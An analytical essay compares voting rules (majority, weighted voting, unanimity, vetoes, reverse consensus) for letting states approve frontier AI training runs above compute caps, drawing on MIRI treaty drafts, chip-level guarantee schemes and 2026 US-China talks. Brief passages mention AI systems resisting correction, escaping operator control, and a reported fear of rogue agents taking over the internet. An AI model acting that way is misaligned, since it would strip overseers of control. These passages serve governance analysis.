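# Voting and veto rules among states for approving frontier AI scale-up

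## What states would be voting on, and what happens if they do not agree

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have states agree to hold back the training of the most powerful models until there is good evidence that those models are safe. Such an agreement needs a rule for deciding when training may go further, and the choice of rule determines who can start or stop a powerful training run. States could require the consent of every member or only a majority, give some members more votes than others, or let an expert recommendation stand unless the members reject it. International organisations already use all these kinds of rules in trade disputes, lending and sanctions decisions.

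Such an agreement would most likely limit training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the largest training runs now take more than 10^26 of them. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a limit on it is easier to check than a limit on what a model can do, because a developer can state the figure before a run begins and very large runs need very large data centres.

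A scale-up here means a frontier training run, or a class of runs, above the agreement's current limit. To get one approved, a developer would apply through its government. The agreement's technical body, an expert staff who evaluate models and recommend limits but do not represent states, would then report on whether alignment is adequate. Alignment is adequate if there are good grounds to expect that the new model will do what its operators intend and will not resist correction. The member states would then decide whether to raise the limit, either for that one run or for everybody. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, has published a draft agreement along these general lines.

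States would have a real decision to make. No existing test can show that a model more capable than any yet built will be safe, so the technical body's report will be a judgement with considerable uncertainty. Two governments can read the same report and disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable.

### Five states and one training run

Suppose five states, A to E, have agreed to cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A and B are the major powers. A company in A wants to train a model with ten times that much compute. The technical body reports that alignment is adequate for a run of that size and recommends approval. A, C and D vote for the run, B votes against it because its own experts read the test results differently, and E abstains.

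| State | Share of population | Share of the agreement's budget | Position on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 40% | For |
| B | 35% | 25% | Against |
| C | 15% | 15% | For |
| D | 15% | 10% | For |
| E | 10% | 10% | Abstains |

Whether the company may go ahead depends on the rule.

| Rule | The run goes ahead if | Result | Smallest group that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half of the members vote for it | Approved, with three of five | Any three states |
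| Qualified majority | A required share above one half votes for it; here 60% of states, which must also hold 60% of the population | Refused: 60% of states, but 55% of the population | B with any one other state |
| Weighted voting | Members holding different numbers of votes (here, by money paid in) cast more than half of them for it | Approved, with 65 votes of 100 | A with any one other state |
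| Unanimity | Every member votes for it | Refused | Any one state |
| Consensus | No member formally objects | Refused | Any one state that objects |
| Veto for each major power | A majority votes for it and neither A nor B votes against | Refused | A alone, or B alone |
| Asymmetric veto | No member uses its right to block scale-up | Refused | Any one state |
| Reverse consensus | The technical body recommends it, and the members do not all agree to overturn the recommendation | Approved | All five states together |

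An abstention blocks approval under unanimity but not under consensus, although the two rules look alike in the table and people often use the words interchangeably. If B withdrew its objection and abstained alongside E, the run would pass by consensus but still fail under unanimity.

The last column gives the blocking minority, the smallest group of members that can stop a decision. It depends on both the threshold and the distribution of votes. If the requirement under weighted voting rises from a bare majority to 70 votes in 100, State A, with 40 votes, can stop any proposal by itself, while State B, with 25, cannot. State A is then what political scientists call a veto player, an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, even if the treaty never uses the word "veto".

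An ordinary veto lets a state block any decision. State A could block a rival's training run, but it could also block a proposal to lower the cap or penalise A's own laboratory. An asymmetric veto only lets each member block scale-up. No member can use it to force scale-up, for instance by refusing to renew the cap.

Reverse consensus shifts power to any state that agrees with the existing recommendation. Here, State A can protect the approval even if the other four states oppose it. If the technical body had recommended refusal, State B could have protected the refusal in the same way.

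There are also two ways to soften unanimity or consensus without giving them up. Under constructive abstention, a member can abstain to let the others act, and need not apply their decision. E's abstention would then no longer block the run, though B's vote against still would. If B also agreed to abstain, the run would go ahead in State A, and B would not have to supply chips or license the finished model. B would still be exposed to the model's risks, which is the obvious difficulty with opting out of a safety decision. Consensus minus one excludes the state whose conduct the others are judging. It would not help A's application, because A is not the state objecting. But if the other four came to believe that A's laboratory had already started the run, they could find A in breach over its own objection.

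### The default outcome

Most of these rules specify only what it takes to pass a proposal. The default outcome is what happens if the voting body reaches no decision, whether because members are deadlocked, the technical body has not finished its report, or too few members turned up. The limit might stay where it is or lapse.

When a treaty requires unanimity, the rule for what happens if states disagree determines whether the most cautious or the least cautious state gets its way. Two such treaties could produce opposite results even if the five governments held the same opinions under both. Under one, the cap of 10^26 FLOP stands until the members vote to raise it, so State B can prevent the run by voting no. Under the other, the cap lapses after two years unless the members vote to renew it, so State A can vote no and its laboratory can start the run once the cap lapses.

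A veto's effect depends on the default, which is what happens if states do not agree. A veto over permission to scale up keeps a pause in place, while a veto over restriction or enforcement lets development continue. The best-known veto, held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, is mostly of the second kind, because when a member uses it, the Council does not act and whatever was going on continues.

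One agreement can easily default to a pause on paper and to continued training in practice. Suppose that raising the cap and penalizing a state for exceeding it both require unanimity. If states do not agree to raise the cap, it stays in place. But if State A trains above it anyway, A can veto the penalty and continue its run. Anyone assessing a proposed treaty therefore has to check separately what happens when states disagree about permission and when they disagree about enforcement.

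States would also have to decide whether to lower the compute cap. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models over time. If any one member can block a reduction, the cap will become less restrictive in this way without a vote to raise it.

### False approval and false refusal

A body that decides on scale-up can mistakenly allow an unsafe scale-up (a false approval) or block a safe one (a false refusal). After a false refusal, the world goes without any benefits the model would have brought to medicine, science or economic growth.

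With the same evidence, a body can usually make false approvals rarer only by making false refusals more common, and vice versa. The right balance depends on how bad each error is. If *p* is the probability that the run is unsafe, *L* is the loss from a false approval and *C* is the loss from a false refusal, then approving has an expected loss of *pL* and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Approval is therefore better only when *p* is below *C* / (*C* + *L*). If a false approval would be 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the run should go ahead only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1%. Governments can disagree about *L* and *C* as sharply as about *p*. A state that expects to own the resulting model will tend to assign a higher *C* than a state that expects to buy access to it.

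The voting rule shifts the balance between approving unsafe runs and blocking safe ones. Simple arithmetic shows by how much, if we assume that each of the five states has a 20% chance of misjudging whether a run is safe, that their mistakes are independent, and that each votes honestly.

| Rule | Chance of approving an unsafe run | Chance of refusing a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five must approve | 5.8% | 5.8% |
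| Four of five must approve | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 67% |
| The run proceeds unless all five refuse | 67% | 0.03% |

Requiring unanimity to approve a run makes a false approval very unlikely but blocks two in three safe runs. Under the rule in the bottom row, a run goes ahead unless every state votes to block it, so safe runs are rarely blocked but unsafe ones are often approved. These results rest on optimistic assumptions. States that rely on the same technical report will tend to make the same mistake, so each extra vote adds less protection than the table implies. Some governments will also vote on considerations other than safety.

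A common reason for leaning towards refusal is that members can correct a false refusal at the next vote but may be unable to correct a false approval. That seems right for any single decision. Over many decisions, however, the losses from refusal add up, and a government convinced that the refusals are mistaken can leave the agreement or start a clandestine programme, hiding restricted work from the other parties. No technical body would examine those runs. A rule that almost never approves anything is therefore not automatically the safest, and how much weight this objection deserves depends on how often outvoted or blocked states cheat or leave.

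### Where things stand in December 2026

No international body can currently approve or block frontier AI scale-up. Today, training continues by default, and a government can decline to sign any limit it dislikes. The United States and China can therefore each already veto a limit that depends on both of them.

Support for some kind of limit grew in September 2026, when the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported his fear that a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to give outside evaluators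 the same kind of access as employees.

Amodei then ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on models that can build improved versions of themselves would be harder still. Amodei compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Of the three, the speed limit is closest to a cap on scale-up, and someone would have to decide when to raise it.

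The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic, Berkowitz reported. ABC News listed global competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to the plan. In Anthropic's follow-up, its public policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law with the power to block unsafe models, which would give the US government a veto over American laboratories. In the same message, she asked Washington to stop selling the most advanced chips to China, although any wider limit would need China's consent.

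Governments have agreed on much less. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides established an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). The White House announced the same two items under the name "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News'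 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though analysts valued the working groups it produced.

The two governments have not settled who else would belong to a wider arrangement. When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for global AI governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Membership affects the choice of voting rule. A pact between two states requires unanimity, but a body open to all UN members would have to choose among all the rules in the table.

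Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports one agreed step, which is that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. On AI, it reports only Xi's remark that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

American officials gave a fuller account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had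 not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to a second-hand account in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reports that Trump rejected strong regulation of AI that day. The dispute over advanced chips remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Washington had tightened its restrictions three days before the meeting.

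These accounts describe no limit on training runs and no body that could impose one. The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists support for "super intelligence" among the summit's themes. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Lenta.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином* (2026), a Russian news report of 5 December. AsiaOne expected the two leaders to take up unfinished business there on tariff cuts and the trade truce.

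## The case for giving each major power a veto over scale-up

The United States and China can each already block an international limit on training by refusing to sign it. A veto over scale-up would also let each country stop the other's training runs, which neither can do now.

The main argument for giving each major power a veto is that the harm from a false approval might be permanent and would spread beyond the country that caused it. If a company trains a model that its operators cannot control, people everywhere face the consequences, including people whose governments judged the training run too dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from this premise. It compares building a single superintelligence,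 an AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task, to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

Without a veto, the most optimistic government decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that if several well-meaning agents can each take a risky step alone, and each follows its own judgement, the step happens more often than is optimal. Suppose two powers each have a 20% chance of misjudging whether a run is safe, and their mistakes are independent. An unsafe run then goes ahead 36% of the time if either power may act alone, but only 4% of the time if both must consent. Requiring both to consent also raises the share of safe runs that are blocked from 4% to 36%. If safe and unsafe runs are equally common, the veto is still the better rule whenever approving an unsafe run does more harm than blocking a safe one.

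There is also a political argument, which is that a great power is unlikely to join an agreement that lets other states outvote it on a technology it considers vital to its security. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report series on controlling AI chips, write that such a state would fear a majority passing a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. If a rule change needs *k* votes out of *n*, a state can be sure of blocking it only by holding more than *n* − *k* votes. If 7 votes out of 10 are needed, for example, it must hold 4. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to bargain for at least a blocking share, which amounts to a veto.

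No one could force an outvoted major power to comply. The economists Maggi and Morelli showed that when no outside authority enforces decisions, members will follow a voting rule only if they have their own reasons to, and unanimity may be the only rule they will follow. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) cites this result to help explain why so many international bodies work by consensus.

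A veto would be especially valuable to whichever power is behind. Aarne and Petrie see a "mutual veto" on training as leverage that a lagging state could use to press the leader to slow down or share its technology, though they do not expect states to exercise the veto very often. Without that kind of leverage, a state with a strong army and weak AI might decide to use its army while it still has the advantage.

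These arguments support different kinds of veto. The danger of irreversible harm supports only an asymmetric veto, which lets each power block scale-up but not new restrictions. The political argument, that governments fear being outvoted, supports an ordinary veto over both, because a majority could hurt a government with a restriction at least as easily as with a permission.

### What the MIRI draft would let each power block

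The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades. Article I contains the ban, and Article II sets the compute limits. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, a threshold less than a hundredth of the compute used in today's largest runs. Models that existed before the agreement could be trained further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need permission.

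Article III gives control to an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council needs consensus for every "proactive" decision, so if its members disagree, nothing changes. A technical body under the Council tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the limits. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General to a four-year term and can end that term early. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

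MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from 2026, describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two powers, acting by "unanimous consensus". That phrase leaves it unclear whether a power could let a decision through by abstaining. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can respond quickly, and arithmetic supports this choice. If each member has an independent 90% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept it is 81% with two members, 59% with five and 21% with fifteen.

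Article IV contains the veto over individual runs. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP begins, the government responsible sends the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must approve in writing before training starts. Either may refuse or demand changes, and the article does not limit the grounds for refusal.

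This requirement covers even fairly small runs in every member country. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. A university in a third country could therefore need signatures from Washington and Beijing for a fairly modest project.

The technical body can allow training above 10^24 FLOP in two ways. It can make exceptions for activities that its Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or safety evaluations, or it can raise the threshold. Either power can veto an exception or a higher threshold. Article XV gives the agreement no end date, so neither power can restore unlimited training by refusing to renew it. A power may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

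On permission to train, then, the MIRI draft comes close to a pure asymmetric veto, and this depends heavily on its having no end date. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) instead recommends a five-year compute cap, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising it. The member states would have to accept those conditions, because some governments worry about AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone might set terms that are too lax for some or too strict for others. If the states cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state that wants to scale up would therefore only have to reject the conditions and then the extension, whereas under the MIRI draft it would have to persuade its rival.

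### Where each power can also block restrictions

The Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that counts as large, and the boundary between permitted and forbidden research if waiting would pose a security risk. Each emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either power can withhold approval.

Suppose researchers discover a training method as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. The Director-General could respond the same day by lowering the ban's threshold from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If China or the United States objected, the threshold would return to 10^24 a month later. The draft leaves open whether the Director-General could then reissue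 the change.

For this threshold, the reversal would matter less than it seems to, because every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP still needs both inspectors' signatures and the more worried power could refuse each one. The other limits have no such protection. The draft defines a large cluster as one with more computing power than 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues think this limit might have to fall to 8. Either power could undo that reduction after thirty days, and owners of the smaller clusters would not need anybody's signature to use them.

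The 10^22 threshold has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then do it without permission. The draft bans the research behind this trend, but if some of that research continued anyway, the two powers would have to agree on a lower threshold.

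Emergency restrictions are oddly weaker than routine changes. Under Article XIV, the technical body's routine changes to definitions and methods stand unless a Council member vetoes them, while an emergency restriction lapses unless both members approve it. A power would therefore have to block a routine change openly, but it could end an emergency restriction by doing nothing.

The Council's decisions on enforcement raise the same difficulty.

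| Article | Decision | What one power can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Pausing a run that shows worrying capabilities | Veto the technical body's pause order |
| VI | Limiting how many AI chips the world makes each year | Block the limit |
| X | Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Block the inspection, even of its own site |
| XI | Finding a state in breach | Block the finding, even against itself |
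| XIV | Amending the agreement | Block the amendment, whether it is stricter or looser |

The entry on pause orders follows from Article III, which applies the veto to the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for emergencies. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this, and a revised draft could easily exempt pause orders. The veto on inspections looks more deliberate, since neither power is likely to let the other send inspectors into its military facilities at will.

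To compensate, the draft leaves much of the enforcement outside the Council. Under Article X, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and the technical body must pass them everything it learns. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may act alone, first with sanctions and as a last resort with sabotage or military force. The Council reviews such action afterwards, but a member with a veto could block any criticism of its own action. If one of the two powers cheats, the other can expect no help from the voting rule and must rely on its own intelligence services and the threat of retaliation.

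The draft is therefore only partly asymmetric. A power cannot use its veto to get permission for a run, but it can use it to block the tightening of most limits and to prevent an official finding of guilt against itself. Given the political argument for vetoes, it is hard to see how the draft could have ruled out these uses entirely and still had a chance of two signatures. It could have narrowed them, for instance by letting emergency restrictions stand until both powers agree to lift them.

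### Building the veto into chips

A written veto works only if the rival power complies or fears the consequences of not complying. Finke assumes the main reason to comply would be reputation, but also describes a more favourable case in which states hold the keys to one another's AI chips, so each could physically stop training by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues mention such locks as an optional addition to their draft. In 2025 they thought versions secure against a determined state were probably two to five years away.

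The chips would need what *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls a guarantee processor. This is a second, tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip and can block work that breaks a set of rules. For example, it could count the operations used to train a model and stop the run when the total reaches a limit.

In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, a small group of major states or blocs would act as approvers for any change to the rules. Each approver would have a secret digital key for signing new rules, and the factory would load the matching public keys into every guarantee processor. The processor would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them, so each approver could veto any change.

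Even if stricter rules were signed, chip operators could keep using the old ones, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes. Sending the chip a signal to stop would not help either, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that each set of rules expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, or one month while the technology is new. A clock on the device would count down the time, and the chip would lock if the owner had not installed new rules by the end.

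If the current rules expire before the approvers agree on the next set, every chip in the world could stop working. Aarne and Petrie's basic design therefore lets some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules.

The fraction has to be large enough to prevent cheating. If one signature were enough for an extension, then after all the approvers had agreed to stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that stricter rules existed. States could request proof from each chip of which rules it is running, but a government could claim that some chips had gone missing. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that adds a serial number or time stamp to every update or extension it signs, so that an approver could not secretly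 sign two that conflict. They leave the details to further research.

Chips could also fall back to a permanent baseline ruleset instead of locking. This ruleset would allow any computation on small clusters, and perhaps allow users to run models that the authorities had already certified as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take those uses away. The ruleset would be hard to build, because engineers could not reliably correct a mistake in it once the chips were in use.

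Aarne and Petrie suggest that, with a baseline in place, one could welcome a veto over everything else, since it would ensure that "AI development can only occur with the consent of all major stakeholders". They offer this as a conceivable view, not a recommendation. The veto would work best if chips for research and development were separate from chips that run finished models, because an approver could then halt frontier training without switching off a hospital's software.

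Another option Aarne and Petrie describe is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to drop forced updates, since chip owners would then install only updates that gave them more freedom. They imagine states adopting a ratchet after a serious AI accident. The first rules would forbid all large computations, and the approvers would add exceptions as they became convinced that particular kinds of work were safe.

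A ratchet combined with unanimous approval lets each power block scale-up, so none can force it on the others. But even if all the powers agree, they can't tighten the rules when new evidence is worse than expected or better algorithms make permitted runs dangerous. For a technology changing this fast, that seems a serious drawback to accept for the sake of protecting chip owners from future restrictions.

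A more useful asymmetry may be possible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that different types of update could need different numbers of signatures. For example, raising the compute limit might require every approver to sign, while lowering it might require only a majority. A chip could distinguish the two by comparing the old and new limits, but it could not determine whether a complicated change in safety rules loosened or tightened them. The greater obstacle is political, because a majority could then impose restrictions on a great power, which is what the great powers want vetoes to prevent.

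### Three approvers who disagree

Suppose the major powers A and B each hold a key, and the smaller states C, D and E share a third. The chips' current rules cap training at 10^26 FLOP and expire in three months. A believes runs of up to 10^27 FLOP are safe, B would allow no more than 10^25, and the smaller states are content with 10^26. New rules need all three signatures, so A can block a lower cap and B can block a higher one. The table shows what happens when the current rules expire.

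| Default outcome | If only B refuses to sign anything | If A and B both refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chips lock | All chips stop | All chips stop |
| Two of the three approvers may extend the current rules | The cap stays at 10^26 FLOP | All chips stop |
| Chips fall back to baseline rules | Frontier training stops, but permitted everyday uses continue | Frontier training stops, but permitted everyday uses continue |

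If the chips lock, B can tell the others to accept a cap of 10^25 FLOP or lose the use of their chips. A would probably prefer a low cap to no working chips. But A can make the same threat to get a cap of 10^27. The state that can endure a shutdown longer will win, and that has little to do with who is right about safety. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips. It could refuse to sign, disable everyone else's chips and carry on alone.

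If two approvers can extend the current rules, A and the bloc of smaller states can keep the 10^26 cap in place without B, so B's threat fails. But A and B could agree to withhold their signatures until the bloc accepted some demand, and the bloc could not extend the rules alone. Aarne and Petrie argue that in any group of three, a rule that needs more than half of the approvers gives any two of them power over the third.

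Aarne and Petrie write that the most risk-tolerant approver will dominate their scheme. Under unanimity, however, whether the most risk-tolerant or the most cautious state prevails depends on what happens by default when states disagree. The example shows how much the two results can differ.

If A, B and the bloc have no existing agreement and training is forbidden until all three consent to it, the highest cap they can all accept is B's, at 10^25 FLOP. If training is instead allowed until all three consent to restrict it, the strictest cap they can all accept is A's, at 10^27 FLOP, which is a hundred times higher. More generally, each state has a highest cap that it considers safe. Unanimity yields the lowest of these caps when permission needs consent, and the highest when restriction does.

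van Elteren and Kleshnina derive the general version of this. In their model, each member has a limit on how demanding a proposal it will let pass, and the lowest of these limits determines what the group can adopt, however many members are opposed. Where the proposal is a restriction, the lowest limit belongs to the state that is least worried about AI. Where it is a permission, it belongs to the state that is most worried.

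Enlarging the group therefore has opposite effects under the two defaults. If permission to scale up requires every member's consent, a new member can lower the cap but not raise it, whereas if restrictions require every member's consent, a new member can raise the cap but not lower it. Aarne and Petrie are considering consent to restrictions, so they warn that a larger set of approvers will usually tolerate more risk. If a cap already exists and some members want it higher while others want it lower, it stays where it is, as the theory of veto players would predict.

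States do not always veto proposals they dislike. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, a member may let a proposal through because blocking it would mean losing too much future cooperation. For example, B might accept a cap slightly above 10^25 FLOP if it needed A's help on trade. The outcome then depends partly on what else the two powers want from each other.

### Hostage-taking and the states without a veto

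One objection to vetoes is that a single member could hold the whole system hostage. Aarne and Petrie's main answer is to let a majority extend the current rules. They add that some people would welcome some hostage-taking, since a group of approvers could use it to demand a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or more safety. This second reply is weaker, because an approver could use the same leverage to demand less safety.

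Under the MIRI draft, if the Council disagrees, the existing limits remain and people can keep using existing AI models. A power that refuses to cooperate can therefore hold up new training but cannot shut down anyone's services. Scher and colleagues consider the difficulty of changing the agreement an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

This does not fully answer the objection. The Council also needs consensus to adopt the technical body's budget and appoint its Director-General, so one power could leave the body without money or a head. Article III provides no fallback for either case. The simplest fix would be to keep last year's budget and the serving Director-General in place until the Council agrees on a change.

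A separate objection is that most of the world would have no vote. Under the MIRI draft, amendments take effect once the Council agrees on them, even though they bind every member state. The United States and China could therefore raise the compute limit together even if everyone else objected.

Scher and colleagues reply, in part, that the two powers lead in AI and would have an outsized say over any agreement, whatever its terms. The draft leaves open which other states might join the Council, and they expect states with real leverage to negotiate for seats. States without a seat would still benefit from joining the agreement. They could own and make AI chips under supervision, which the draft forbids for states outside the agreement. They could also request inspections, propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council could invite some of them to its debates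 and show them sensitive information, but they would not vote.

Restricting the veto to two powers is plausible as a prediction about power, but it is hard to justify using the main argument for the veto. If each major power must consent because a false approval could harm everybody, then Brazil and Nigeria have the same claim to be asked. The restriction is based on who could wreck the agreement by staying out, not on who would suffer from a mistake. Two vetoes make a false approval unlikely only if the two governments judge the evidence separately, but both might want the same run to go ahead for commercial or military reasons.

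Under Finke's proposal, if agreement among all the signatories looks too unlikely, they could name a subset whose consent would be enough to move to the next phase. This would make a safe scale-up easier to approve, but would take the veto away from every signatory outside the subset.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which the smaller states act together as one approver, like C, D and E in the example. That would give them a real veto without adding a hundred new ones. The bloc would still need its own rule for deciding when to sign, and if that rule were unanimity, each member would hold a veto. So even an agreement built on great-power vetoes would probably need majority voting somewhere.

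## The case for majority and qualified-majority decisions

Under majority voting, no single state can block a decision until the others meet its demands. If a government refuses to lower a compute cap until it gets a trade concession, the other members can outvote it.

Under majority voting, states can also tighten limits at a pace closer to that of the technology. A compute cap has to keep falling to stay equally strict as algorithms improve. If each member of a fifteen-state council has an independent 90% chance of accepting a reduction, it passes more than 99.9% of the time under a simple majority rule and 21% of the time under unanimity.

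Majority voting also makes a wide membership workable. Countries such as Brazil and Nigeria could each have a vote, whereas if each of nearly 200 countries had a veto, almost no proposal would pass. A decision that most of the world's governments voted for should carry more authority than an agreement between two rivals.

However, the same rule makes a cap easier to raise. Majority voting therefore appeals mostly to people who expect the typical government to be at least as cautious as those of the United States and China. That expectation seems plausible, because a country without a frontier laboratory shares the danger but owns none of the models. But such a country might also vote for scale-up in return for cheap access to the results.

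### A treaty draft that decides by majority

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It sets the same compute limits as MIRI's two-power agreement, including a ban on "any training run exceeding 1e24 FLOP", but puts them under an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) that decides mostly by majority. Its drafters warn that they are "not well-versed in international law" and that their numbers are guesses.

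Article III gives every member state one vote in a Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year, sets overall policy and adopts the budget. The Conference also elects ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council, for two-year terms. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats, without a veto. The article sets a quorum for the Conference but doesn't specify what majority its decisions need, while the Council's thresholds are clearer. The last column of the table assumes that every member votes.

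| Decision | Wording in the draft | Smallest group that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing technical definitions, including compute limits | "a majority vote from the Executive Council" | 8 of 15 Council members |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | "approval by a majority of the Executive Council" | 8 of 15 |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | "two-thirds majority" | 6 of 15 |
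| Exempting an activity from the training limits | "two thirds majority vote of the Executive Council" | 6 of 15 |
| Amending the treaty | "accepted by all State Parties (with no negative votes)" | Any one member state |

If the ten elected members vote together, they can pass any measure within the Council's power, even when all five permanent members object.

As in MIRI's two-power draft, the Director-General's emergency changes to the compute limits lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. Here, however, neither the United States nor China can block approval alone. Members first seek consensus, but if they have not reached it after 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Both countries could oppose a lower limit and still lose by thirteen votes to two.

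Oddly, loosening the limits for one activity seems to take more Council votes than loosening them for everybody. Under Article IV, the Council needs ten votes out of fifteen to exempt a single activity, such as medical research, from the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under Article XIV, the technical body and eight Council members could apparently raise the limit for everybody. A state might object that a large increase was one of the "fundamental revisions" that require an amendment, and the Council would then probably have to settle the dispute, again by majority.

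If each of the fifteen members has an independent 20% chance of misjudging a run, a simple majority of eight would approve 0.4% of unsafe runs and refuse 0.4% of safe ones. Requiring ten votes would cut false approvals to about 0.01% but raise false refusals to 6%, and requiring unanimity would raise false refusals to 96%. Real members' mistakes would not be fully independent, but the comparison still favours a qualified majority for approving scale-up. A better draft might let a simple majority lower the limits and require two thirds to raise them.

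Majorities also control enforcement, which either power could block under the two-power draft. Eight votes are enough to send inspectors to a suspected site. The host must admit them within 24 hours, although it can reject individual inspectors. Eight votes are also enough to find a state in violation, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other members act against it, possibly with military force.

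Amendments are much harder to pass. A third of the member states must support considering one, and any single state can then block it. If the Council recommends an amendment, the amendment passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days, so a government that misses the deadline has in effect consented. Changes to the voting procedures count as amendments, so one small state could preserve majority rule even if every major power wanted to end it.

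When MIRI's researchers published their two-power agreement later in 2025, they kept most of these articles but replaced the fifteen-member Council with two members deciding by consensus. The change suggests they did not expect the major powers to accept a Council that could outvote them.

Other treaty drafts leave the voting rule open. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also starts with a ban above 10^24 FLOP. Member states would review the limit in Geneva at least once a year, and a future agency could lift it if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The draft gives neither the states nor the agency a voting rule, so they would have to negotiate one after the ban had taken effect, when a government that disliked the ban would have reason to hold out for a veto.

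### How the IAEA's Board of Governors votes

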